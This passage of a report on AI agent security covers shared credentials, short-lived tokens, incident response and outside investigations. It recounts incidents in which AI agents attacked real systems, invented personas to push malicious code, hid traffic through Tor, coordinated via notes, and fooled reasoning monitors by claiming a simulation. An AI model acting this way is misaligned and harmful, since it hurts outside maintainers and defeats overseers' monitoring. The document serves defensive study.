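AI reviewers need testing before anyone relies on them. Anthropic warns that Claude Ship "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues" and advises most customers to start in a mode that only observes, according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*. At Anthropic, new AI reviewers begin by posting comments for people to approve, and Clinton's team tries to slip malicious changes past them. Staff also check a sample of the automated approvals, with more checks on riskier code.

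Companies could test their human reviewers in much the same way, by occasionally submitting a change with a deliberate fault and withdrawing it before release. Yu and colleagues suggest other measures against habitual approval, such as rotating reviewers and rechecking long unbroken runs of approvals, but have not tested them. Unlike these measures, planted faults show how much reviewers catch. If a team's reviewers miss most of the planted faults, the team is asking them to read too much, even if its records show an approval for every change.

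## Replacing shared and long-lived credentials

Programs that share a credential are hard to tell apart in the records, as Manji and the agents were at Bashi AI. Companies can now replace many shared and long-lived credentials with tokens that each belong to one program and expire within minutes. This protects companies well against keys left in public files, but much less if the old keys still work.

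### Why teams share credentials

A prototype usually starts with one API key, which a developer copies from the provider's website into a configuration file to get the program working quickly. If the prototype becomes a product, colleagues copy the file with the key in it, and several programs depend on that key by the time anybody wants separate ones.

*1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) also reports that one in five developers in the 1Password survey of security and engineering staff shared credentials through Slack, email or another messaging tool, and 43% did not use a dedicated secrets manager, a program that stores credentials and supplies them on request. Lack of knowledge is probably not the main reason, because 27% of the IT and security staff also shared credentials by message. Pressure to adopt AI may contribute, since 65% of developers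 said their employers expected or encouraged them to use agents, but only 33% said they had a secure way to do so.

Setup guides can make the problem worse. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) criticises official MCP guides that put keys directly into a configuration file, which developers may upload with their code. Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, recalls that almost all the first sample programs used broad credentials that never expired. The official examples later improved, but by then thousands of developers had followed the original pattern.

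Sometimes a developer has no better credential to use. OAuth is a standard that lets a user give a program limited, temporary access without handing over a permanent key. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that some services don't support OAuth, so users of many agent tools have to supply long-term keys. According to Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*, three in four plugins for Microsoft Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security teams, can use a long-lived key, which administrators typically create under a user's or service's account. Crane at PocketOS was in a similar position with Railway's tokens.

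### The cost of one key for 1,000 programs

Suppose that 1,000 workloads (running programs or automated jobs) share one credential, and that each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others. The chance that the credential leaks is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.632,

or about 63%. To bring this down to 5%, the team would have to cut each workload's chance of a leak from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,500.

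When each workload has its own credential, a leak does far less damage and is much easier to fix, but leaks are no rarer. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 credentials leaks is still 63%.

| | One shared credential | 1,000 separate credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one leak in a year | 63% | 63% |
| Workloads whose access a thief gains from one leak | 1,000 | 1 |
| Workloads that stop when staff revoke a leaked credential | 1,000 | 1 |
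| Average number of workloads stopped in a year | 632 | 1 |

The 63% figure assumes that leaks are independent, which makes it too high for many real systems. If all the workloads run from the same template, one mistake may expose the key in hundreds of them at once, so the leaks cluster in fewer incidents.

Staff who put off revoking a shared key have reason to fear an outage. In 1Password's survey, 38% of respondents said that credential problems, such as an expired or revoked credential, had caused disruptions or delays at their company. GitGuardian observes that teams copy credentials into build systems, code and containers, and then often choose to "do nothing" about a leak because inaction doesn't break anything.

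### How many keys leak, and how long they work

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in code published on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Secrets for AI services rose by 81%, to about 1.28 million. Configuration files for MCP tools contained 24,008 secrets, and 2,117 of these (8.8%) worked when GitGuardian found them. Some of the others may also have worked, because GitGuardian cannot test many kinds of secret.

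In GitGuardian's latest check, 77% of the working secrets it had found in 2025 were still valid, compared with 70% from 2024, 66% from 2023 and 64% from 2022. Owners had revoked about a quarter of the 2025 secrets. If they initially revoked a similar share of the 2022 secrets, they revoked only about one in six of the rest over the next three years, so a secret that survives its first year will probably stay valid for a long time.

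Rotation is harder when a machine holds several copies of a key. In late 2025, an npm worm called Shai-Hulud 2 collected files from thousands of computers that had installed altered packages. GitGuardian examined data from 6,943 of these machines and found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Most of the machines were build servers, so many of the exposed secrets came from infrastructure that whole teams used.

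AI coding tools have added to the leaks, though perhaps less than the yearly averages suggest. GitGuardian found an exposed credential in 3.2% of the code submissions that Claude Code helped write in 2025, compared with 1.5% across public GitHub. By December the rate for Claude Code had fallen to about the same as for human-written code.

Convenience features can also leak secrets. If a user chooses "don't ask again" when Claude Code asks permission to run a command, the tool saves an approval rule in a settings file. A rule that contains the exact command also contains any password in it. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that the security company Apiiro found 1,379 secrets in 1,122 of these files on public GitHub, about 1% of the settings files it located. Apiiro did not test whether the secrets worked, and two common scanning tools both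 missed 215 of the files. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, replied that the tool tells Git to ignore the file, so users must have added it by hand, and that his team was looking at ways to prevent the leaks.

Skverer's team at the security company Astrix examined how 5,205 MCP servers, programs that connect agents to a service, obtain their credentials. About 53% relied on static keys or tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. The team had a language model read each project's introductory file, not its code, and the model could not classify the credentials of another 26.4%. Even if all of those servers used OAuth, OAuth's share would be only about 35%, so static keys would still be more common. The data are from October 2025, though, and MCP has spread since then.

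Most of these figures come from companies that sell a remedy, including 1Password, GitGuardian (tools for finding secrets) and Astrix (access controls for agents). 1Password reported that 86% of respondents said their company had experienced at least one of nine credential problems, but that total counts difficulty in auditing credentials the same as a breach. Respondents worked at companies with at least 250 employees, where one person may know little about what happens in other departments. Their answers about their own habits are better evidence, though they may understate the problem because people don't like admitting to bad practice. GitGuardian's counts aren't affected by the wording of a question, but they depend on what its software classes as a secret.

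### Tokens that expire after the task

A workload doesn't need to store a permanent key if it can prove its identity each time it needs access. This takes five steps:

1. An administrator registers the workload with an issuer, a service that supplies tokens, and sets what the workload may do.
2. When the workload starts, the platform that runs it provides a signed statement of its identity, such as which job from which code repository is running.
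3. The workload sends this statement to the issuer, which checks the signature and looks up the rules for that workload.
4. If the rules allow the request, the issuer returns a token for that task, which expires within minutes.
5. The workload uses the token, and the service logs every action under that workload's identity.

Staff can then cut off one workload by deleting its rule, which was impossible with OpenAI's shared credential.

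Replacing a year-long key with a ten-minute token cuts the time a thief has to use it from up to a year to at most ten minutes. The short lifetime largely solves the problem of keys in public files, since the token will usually have expired before anyone finds it. It helps much less against an attacker who is already inside the machine and can use the token immediately.

A short-lived credential can also still have excessive permissions. The agent at PocketOS deleted the production volume in nine seconds, so a ten-minute token with the same permissions would have allowed the same deletion. The administrator still has to decide in the first step what the workload needs, and may be tempted to allow everything because that is quicker.

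The token issuer becomes a valuable target because anyone who controls it can obtain tokens for many workloads. Central services that hold other people's keys carry a similar risk. GitGuardian researchers found that a flaw in Smithery.ai, which hosts MCP servers, exposed a token with far too many permissions. An attacker could have used the token to run code on more than 3,000 servers and reach the keys of thousands of customers. A company that centralises its credentials should give the issuer its strongest protection and divide administrative duties so that one stolen administrator login cannot give access to everything.

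### Trusted publishing

Software registries have adopted a form of this system called trusted publishing. A maintainer tells the registry once which code repository and automated job may publish a package. At each release, the registry checks the job's identity with the build platform and returns a short-lived token. PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023 and npm did in July 2025, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. Cline switched to it after an outsider used its old npm token.

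PyPI's *Trusted Publishing is popular, now for GitLab Self-Managed and Organizations* (2025) reports that the share of files uploaded through Trusted Publishing rose from about 10% in February 2024 to over 25% in October 2025. By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 projects were using it, according to PyPI (2025). But total uploads also grew, from 241,000 files a month to 377,000, so uploads by other methods still rose, from roughly 217,000 to about 280,000.

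*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found signed build records on 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones, counting only packages that release new versions regularly. These records show which automated job built a release. They are only a rough measure of trusted publishing, because a job can create one and still log in with a long-lived token.

GitHub, which owns npm, had planned to let adoption grow on its own, but changed course after attacks spread through the registry. According to VentureBeat, npm withdrew its "classic" tokens and limited the lifetime of newer ones. On philna.sh (2026), a developer describes having to change how he published his packages because his long-lived tokens no longer worked. Forcing people to switch is disruptive, but it disables old keys that their owners would never have revoked.

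On 11 May 2026, an attacker got into the build process of TanStack, a collection of tools for building websites, and took a short-lived token from its memory while the token was valid. The attack disproved GitHub's (2025) claim, made when it launched trusted publishing on npm, that these credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". *CVE-2026-45321* (NVD, 2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that the attacker published through TanStack's legitimate trusted-publishing identity. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) counts 84 malicious versions published in six minutes.

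Such attacks still seem to be a small part of the problem. Santos-Grueiro collected npm's malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026 and found 4,229 malicious versions, of which attackers had published 119 through a project's own trusted publisher. TanStack's 84 versions probably make up most of the 119. The low share may partly reflect how few projects used trusted publishing for much of that period, so it doesn't show how much safer the projects that used it were.

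In six of 12 attacks examined more closely, the attacker held only a publishing token, which could not have been stolen from a project that had none. In the other six, the attacker controlled the maintainer's registry account and could have changed the publishing settings. By eliminating the need for these tokens, trusted publishing removes a common route for attackers, but maintainers also have to protect their registry accounts.

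Users can check the signed records too. pnpm, a program for installing JavaScript packages, has an optional rule that refuses a release if the evidence of its origin is weaker than an earlier release's. Santos-Grueiro calculated that the rule would have blocked 17 of 41 malicious releases from the 12 attacks, and that the attackers could have evaded it in 15 of those 17 cases by adding evidence. A strict one-day wait before installing any new release would have kept out 36 of the 41, because registries usually removed the malicious versions within hours.

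### Old keys that still work

Installing a new login system doesn't cancel the old credentials. In March 2026, attackers altered Axios, a widely used JavaScript package. Its maintainers had already set up trusted publishing for the main version, but SecurityWeek reported that their publishing job still supplied a long-lived token, and npm uses the token when it receives both credentials. The United Nations University concludes that the old token was effectively the login for every release. Releases kept working, so nothing would have looked wrong.

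Deleting that token would have been sensible but might not have stopped the attack. The attacker also controlled the lead maintainer's account and, as Santos-Grueiro notes, could have replaced the trusted publisher. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, had found in its assessment of npm's system that someone could still publish with a token after a project had switched to trusted publishing, and that someone who took over an account could turn trusted publishing off. The foundation judged the system not yet ready for critical projects.

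Similarly, in 2024 attackers published two malicious versions of Ultralytics' image-recognition software on PyPI through the project's own automated publishing job, and then two more with an access token that nobody had revoked.

Until September 2026, npm allowed only one trusted-publishing setup per package, which was awkward for projects that used different jobs for test and final releases. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) acknowledges that some maintainers therefore kept a long-lived token for the releases that setup did not cover. A package can now have up to ten setups.

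New setups also use staged publishing by default, so the automated job uploads a release but a maintainer has to approve it with a second login factor. This would make an attack like the one on TanStack harder, since a stolen job token could no longer publish on its own. According to npm's documentation, setups from before 3 September keep their existing behaviour, so projects that adopted trusted publishing early have to turn on the extra protection themselves.

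Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, found a way to stop old credentials from remaining valid after replacement. The TanStack attack exposed its credentials on 11 May 2026, and its staff replaced the ones they knew about. The company acknowledged in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that "We missed one." An intruder used that credential to copy all of the company's code repositories and demanded a ransom, which the company refused to pay.

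On 18 May, Grafana Labs froze all non-critical changes to its code. When it began lifting the freeze eight days later, each repository had to pass a full review and switch to short-lived credentials with narrow permissions before its developers could resume work. This gave every team an immediate reason to finish the switch. The process took a lot of engineering time, including a review of 280 connected applications. Another company could apply the same condition to one group of repositories at a time, without waiting for an attack.

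### Keeping secrets away from agents

An agent can find any key that its user's files contain. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that repeatedly read whole configuration files over ten sessions and exposed production passwords. The example comes from NordLayer, a security company, so it may not be typical, but the agent at PocketOS found its token in a similar way.

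A secret broker is a program that holds credentials for an agent. The simplest kind takes a key from secure storage and gives it to a tool when the tool starts. Astrix released one with Skverer's study. It keeps keys out of configuration files, but Skverer acknowledges that it doesn't limit what they can access or make them expire sooner, and other software on the machine may still be able to read them. A stronger design adds the key to each request after the request has left the agent's environment, so the agent never has the key.

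The broker also needs rules about which requests to allow. If PocketOS had kept its Railway token in a broker that accepted any request, the agent could still have used it to delete the volume. A broker that accepted only changes to web domains would have rejected that request. But somebody has to write and maintain these rules for every service, including services whose own tokens can't be restricted in this way.

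Biometric Update's *1Password, Keycard present tools for secure AI agent credential delegation* reports that 1Password has extended its work with OpenAI to credentials for the coding agent Codex. Help Net Security reports that 1Password is also building a broker that links each credential to a particular agent and to the person who authorised it. Neither report gives evidence of fewer thefts or accidents.

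Linking credentials to agents requires each agent to have its own identity, as Manji proposed for Bashi AI. A separate identity lets the company give an agent less access than its user has, see what the agent did, and cut it off without locking out the user. In 1Password's survey, 35% of respondents said their companies managed agents through the same systems as human employees, and 21% said their companies had no formal approach yet.

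Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, proposes giving each agent a separate key for each service, held in secure hardware that the agent cannot read. A person would sign a document listing the services and actions the agent may use and when the permission ends. Certain risky actions would need fresh approval, perhaps on the person's phone. An agent that delegates work to another agent could pass on only some of its own permissions.

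The design would make it much clearer who had authorised an action. But Ganesan hasn't built a full version, so its cost and reliability are unknown. An attacker who misleads the agent could still misuse any action on the approved list. If fresh approvals were needed often, people might grant them as readily as Claude Code's users approved single commands.

### Revocation by the issuer

Some long-lived keys will remain in use for years because the services that need them support no other way to authenticate. When one leaks, the company that issued it can revoke it, as xAI could have done with its two leaked keys.

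Waiting for owners to replace leaked credentials often fails. In joint research with Google, GitGuardian studied leaked private keys, including some that attackers could have used to impersonate websites. It sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 affected organisations, and fewer than 10% responded. GitGuardian then contacted the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, and they revoked all the certificates. The authorities could act for all the owners, and revoking compromised certificates was already part of their job.

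AI companies are also often hard to reach. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* describes a study in which the security company Wiz set out to examine 50 leading AI companies and found that 65% had leaked working secrets. Half of Wiz's warnings never arrived or got no answer.

Automatic revocation cancels a leaked key without anyone having to read an email. A scanner finds the key in public code and sends it to the issuer's system, which checks that the key is real, cancels it and notifies the customer. This works only if scanners recognise the issuer's keys, and they can be slow to add new companies. GitGuardian found 113,000 keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in 2025 and blames part of the growth in AI leaks on this delay. Wiz advises companies with a new key format to tell scanning firms about it early.

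The main objection to revoking leaked keys automatically is that it may shut down a customer's product in the middle of the night. An issuer can reduce the disruption by giving each program its own key. It can also prevent malicious reports by requiring the sender to submit the whole key, since a stranger can only do that if the key has leaked. A short grace period would disrupt customers less, but a thief could use the key during that time too. If a key is already public, revoking it immediately is usually better.

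## Turning alerts and reports into decisions

An issuer can cancel a leaked key automatically because a working key in public code is almost always a mistake. Most alerts are harder to interpret, so a person has to decide whether they justify stopping somebody's work. That decision is much easier if the organisation has already settled who makes it and on what grounds.

### Seven stages

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, responded to such an alert in July 2026. It was running cybersecurity tests on seven models, with internet access enabled and without the developers' filters against hacking. On the morning of 28 July, its monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began checking within minutes and found that an agent using Anthropic's Claude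 Mythos 5, a model available only to selected organisations, had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it.

Staff declared an incident, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, according to the institute's incident report. The maintainer had refused the change, and the institute found no evidence of real harm. But the agents had started acting outside their task on 25 July, so detection took up to three days.

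| Stage | What to settle beforehand | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Which activity raises an alert, and who is on call for it at each hour | The first sign is a side effect, such as odd network traffic |
| Judge | Which behaviour counts as serious, and how long a responder has to rule it out | A responder finds an explanation and closes the alert |
| Escalate | Who comes next if the first person doesn't answer, and after how many minutes | The alert waits until Monday |
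| Decide | Who may stop the work without asking, and what the system does if nobody decides | The work continues by default |
| Contain | What to shut off, in what order, and which records to save first | Staff destroy the evidence along with the threat |
| Recover | Who approves a restart, and what they must know first | The same weakness goes back into use |
| Learn | Who writes the review, and who checks that the repairs happened | The next team repeats the mistake |

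The institute was weakest at detection. Its general network monitoring detected the agents, but it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that missing monitoring was the common failure in the year's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the institute. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. That is slightly harsh on the institute, whose security team did raise the alarm. In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, called the test "good science and reasonable practice", though he too had a reservation about the monitoring.

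The institute traces the gap to its decision, made for earlier models, that open internet access was an acceptable risk. It says it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as the models improved. Staff must now justify internet access for a test, and the institute is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

An escalation procedure needs to specify what happens when nobody answers. Suppose a team gets 500 urgent pages a year, each sent to two people on call who independently miss one in ten. Both will miss about five a year (500 × 0.1 × 0.1), and more if a fault in the paging service can block pages to both at once. The system therefore needs an instruction it can carry out without them, such as pausing the run if nobody has answered within 20 minutes of the first page.

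### When to stop the work

A responder seldom knows whether an alert is real, but stopping can be worthwhile at surprisingly long odds. Suppose that pausing a run costs $50,000 in idle computers and lost time, that an uncontained breach would cost $20 million, and that the pause would prevent the breach. If p is the chance that the breach is real, stopping saves p × $20 million on average. It is worthwhile when

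p > 50,000 / 20,000,000 = 0.0025,

or 0.25%, which is one chance in 400. A responder who is 99% sure that an alert is harmless should therefore still stop the run, because the remaining 1% represents an expected loss of $200,000.

The threshold depends on the assumptions. If a pause would prevent only half of such breaches, because the damage is often already done, the threshold doubles to 0.5%. If a breach would cost $2 million, it rises to 2.5%. Both are probably still far below the level of suspicion at which most people would feel entitled to halt a colleague's work. The calculation changes more when stopping is itself dangerous. Halting a system that routes emergency calls, unlike halting a test, could injure people rather than just waste money.

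Staff on call also weigh a pause differently from their employer. The cost of a pause is certain and visible, and everyone knows who ordered it, whereas a breach probably won't happen, and many people would share the blame if it did. Suppose a responder feels half the cost of a needless pause, through an angry colleague and an awkward meeting, but only a hundredth of the cost of a breach. Their personal threshold for pausing is then $25,000 / $200,000, or 12.5%, which is fifty times the organisation's. When the probability of a breach falls between the two thresholds, even a conscientious person may let a run continue that the organisation would want stopped. Similar incentives may have influenced the OpenAI staff who let a test continue in June.

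Unclear authority widens the gap. A responder who isn't sure they may stop a run has to weigh the risk of a reprimand as well as the cost of the pause. Written authority removes that risk, provided managers don't complain the first time someone uses it on a false alarm.

Making the pause cheaper may help even more. If responders can freeze one agent at a cost of $500 and leave the others running, the organisation's threshold falls to 0.0025%, and few colleagues will object. This is another reason to give each agent its own credential, since responders need to know which agent triggered the alert before they can freeze it.

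### Too many alerts

Serious misbehaviour is rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. A monitor that catches 99% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would raise about 1,000 false alarms over 100,000 runs. If each alert had only a one-in-400 chance of being real, staff who stopped work for every one might do little else.

| | 10 harmful runs | 1 harmful run |
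|---|---|---|
| Real alerts | About 10 | About 1 |
| False alerts | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Chance that an alert is real | 0.98% | 0.10% |
| Cost of pausing for every alert | $50 million | $50 million |
| Loss prevented | $198 million | $20 million |

With ten harmful runs, staff should pause for every alert even though 99 in 100 are false. With only one, pausing every time loses about two and a half times what it saves. If a quick check before the pause dismisses 90% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real ones, about 101 alerts remain, each with a 0.93% chance of being real, which is high enough to make pausing worthwhile again. The check has to be quick because a real breach continues during the check.

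The evidence suggests that people pay less attention as alerts accumulate, which these sums don't account for. The testers in Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, and METR's staff had seen so many spurious errors that they missed a theft. A thousand false alarms therefore also make people less likely to read the one real alert properly.

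Security monitoring can produce far more material than people could read. In September 2026, Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during tests, because a misconfiguration had left the internet connected. To look for more cases, it searched about 481 million transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. A first automatic pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access. At a minute each, one person would need about 77 working years to read those. Anthropic had Claude review them instead, and Claude found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. The search wasn't urgent, so it doesn't show how well the method would work during an attack.

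AI used to sort alerts can be misled by the reasoning of the model it monitors. Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the worst incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But in the attack on Hugging Face, the agents often wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing, and reading it would have helped. Companies therefore have good reason to run both monitors that read reasoning and monitors that block actions.

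### Guidance and preparation

The main US guidance on incident response, NIST's Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3 of 2025, covers cybersecurity in general. It arranges its recommendations under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) so that organisations use the lessons of an incident to improve all six. An AI company can apply most of it unchanged, including the advice to specify which roles have the authority to shut down equipment.

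The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published an AI playbook in January 2025 that deals mainly with sharing information. It describes what AI developers and users can voluntarily tell the agency about an incident or vulnerability, and what the agency does with that information. The response framework from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, is closer to a working manual. It adapts the usual stages of incident response to attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read.

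All this guidance is voluntary. It mostly addresses attacks by outsiders, so it is less useful to a responder whose own test agent is attacking someone else. Each organisation still has to choose its own stopping threshold, because the consequences differ so much between systems.

Few companies seem to have prepared. Security MEA's *56% of Organisations Use Embedded AI, Creating Governance Gaps* reports a survey by Optro in which 31% of organisations had AI incident response procedures and 34% kept a formal inventory of their AI models. Without an inventory, staff may not know where a misbehaving model runs, and a plan to shut it down is then of little use. More than half of the organisations used AI built into other suppliers' software, which employees often don't recognise as AI.

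Optro sells software for managing such risks, and Security MEA gives no sample size, so the 31% is a rough indication at best. It also counts companies that have procedures, whether or not they have practised them. A company can learn more about itself by sending a realistic false alert on a Sunday and timing how long somebody takes to pause the run. If the on-call engineer spends 40 minutes looking for someone with permission, the company learns that its written plan doesn't work and loses no more than a short pause in the run.

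### Reports from outside

Outsiders often notice a problem first, but AI companies have a poor record of answering them. Cline left a detailed report unanswered for 39 days, and about half of the warnings that Wiz sent to AI companies about leaked secrets never arrived or got no reply.

A channel for outside reports needs someone who acknowledges each one within a day or two and passes serious ones to the same on-call staff who handle internal alerts. The sender also needs a second contact in case the first doesn't respond. Many companies send all outside reports to a bug bounty programme, which suits a subtle software fault that can wait a week but is too slow for a working key exposed in public code.

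Agents create a new difficulty because the people who see them misbehave may not know whom to tell. In the institute's incident, the maintainer refused the malicious change, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment. They could hardly have guessed that a British government body was running the agent, because it used invented identities and hid its traffic through Tor. Hugging Face was in the same position when it disclosed an attack by unknown AI agents.

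The platform where the agent acts is probably the best place to send such reports, since it can remove accounts without knowing who runs them. After finding the problem, the institute told GitHub, which helped remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted. If organisations that test agents gave platforms an emergency contact in advance, a platform could also ask them whether a strange account was theirs.

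### Reviews, near misses and root causes

In a blame-free review, staff describe what they knew at the time and why their decision seemed sensible, and managers agree beforehand not to punish honest mistakes. Without that promise, people have good reason to leave out awkward details, which are usually the most useful. The institute's report follows this approach by identifying the outdated judgement about internet access without naming whoever made it. It also lists what limited the damage. The institute concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being alert, with no technical barrier behind them.

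First reviews can be wrong, so a company should set a date for a second one. On 30 July, Anthropic described three of its four incidents as closer to operational failures, saying Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite plenty of evidence against it. It admitted it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. It had also missed the fourth incident in its first search of about 141,000 transcripts, and found it in August while collecting material for an outside investigation by METR that had not yet begun.

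A near-miss log records events that did no harm but could have. The institute's incident shows how sharing such logs might help. One of its agents left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used what it had left. In May, OpenAI's staff had seen agents leaving notes for each other, but the company did not mention this in its first public account on 21 July. The institute's test began to go wrong four days later. A warning would have given the institute a reason to look for such messages, though it might not have changed the test.

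On 28 July, the day of the institute's alert, METR proposed independent investigations of this kind of incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to let outside researchers lead the investigations of the worst ones, or at least review those investigations in depth. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents at major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

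METR's proposed investigation has two parts. In the first, investigators establish what happened, which safeguards were running, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. In the second, they look for the cause in the model's training and assess whether the company's planned remedy would address it. They would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They might also remove part of the training data and retrain the model to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

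### METR's six days at OpenAI

The day after the proposal appeared, METR reached a much narrower agreement with OpenAI. METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The formal period ran from 26 June to 13 July, though almost every transcript the team read dated from 7 July or later.

Under the agreement, Wijk and colleagues could answer seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI had asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the incident. The agreement left out three topics METR had proposed: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other conditions, and how training had produced the behaviour.

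The team could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was sensible containment, but it prevented the most direct test of why the model had behaved as it did. A company could decide in advance to keep a sealed copy that investigators may run on an isolated machine. The transcripts also lacked the time of each action, and container resets had erased parts of many of them.

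OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except the scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except what they note in the text. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

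Critics said the investigation's team was too small and the period it covered too short, particularly because that period excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. They also argued that a company that can redact a report and decide whether to invite its authors back has influence over the report, even if the company never complains. They said few other industries would call such an investigation independent.

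Wijk and colleagues concede part of this. They knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and this affected some of their choices in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. The criticism is strongest on scope, because a company that chooses the questions can keep its worst decisions out of the investigation. It applies less to the findings. OpenAI invited the team back twice to fix gaps in the data, and the collection grew from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion, to about 1,300 that covered nearly all the agents on the message board.

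Nobody could read that much text in six days, so the team relied on summaries from GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents. The summaries tended to adopt the agents' viewpoint. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues noticed no outright lies in the summaries but couldn't rule them out. A model from a different developer would have given them a second set of summaries to compare.

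Anthropic's agreement with METR about its own four incidents is more generous. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and lets employees share confidential information. These terms are much closer to what METR had proposed, although an extension still needs Anthropic's consent.

### Two analyses of the July test

In October, the institute and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did in the institute's test. They had shared findings, and a few researchers at each could read the full transcripts, so the analyses are not fully independent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model's unauthorised actions affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

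Both teams replayed the incident. For the institute's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary the model had been working from, then let it continue in a simulation. Even after 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, the model carried on with the attack in every sample. When asked directly under the same conditions, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. In Anthropic's replays, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, the model began the attack 83% of the time from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

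Responders judging an alert may ask the agent whether what it is doing is safe. Mythos 5 could answer correctly and still continue the attack, so the answer is no reason to relax or leave the agent running.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out that the two organisations differ on why newer models behave better. The institute built 100 simulated scenarios and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that someone was testing their conduct, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not attribute the improvement to better training.

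Anthropic has some evidence for the more hopeful explanation. In its September review, adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. This shows that training can help, but not how much of the fall from 60% to almost nothing was due to training. Until somebody tests the newer models in a setting they don't recognise as a test, anyone who gives them internet access would be wise to plan for a rate higher than 0.3%.

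Anthropic also said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. That may be true of its live monitors, but they did not cover the institute's test.

Both October analyses concentrate on the model. The fullest account of the human decisions, including the decision to leave internet access open without purpose-built monitoring, is still the institute's August report on itself. The institute is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review. In August, the institute and METR were still discussing the review's scope, which will determine whether METR examines those decisions as well as the model's conduct.

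## Laws, auditors and courts

METR can examine only what the UK institute agrees to show it, and the same was true at OpenAI. Governments and courts can ask for more than a company offers. Since September 2026, six large AI companies have promised the US government that they will let outside auditors check their controls.

### The White House Accord

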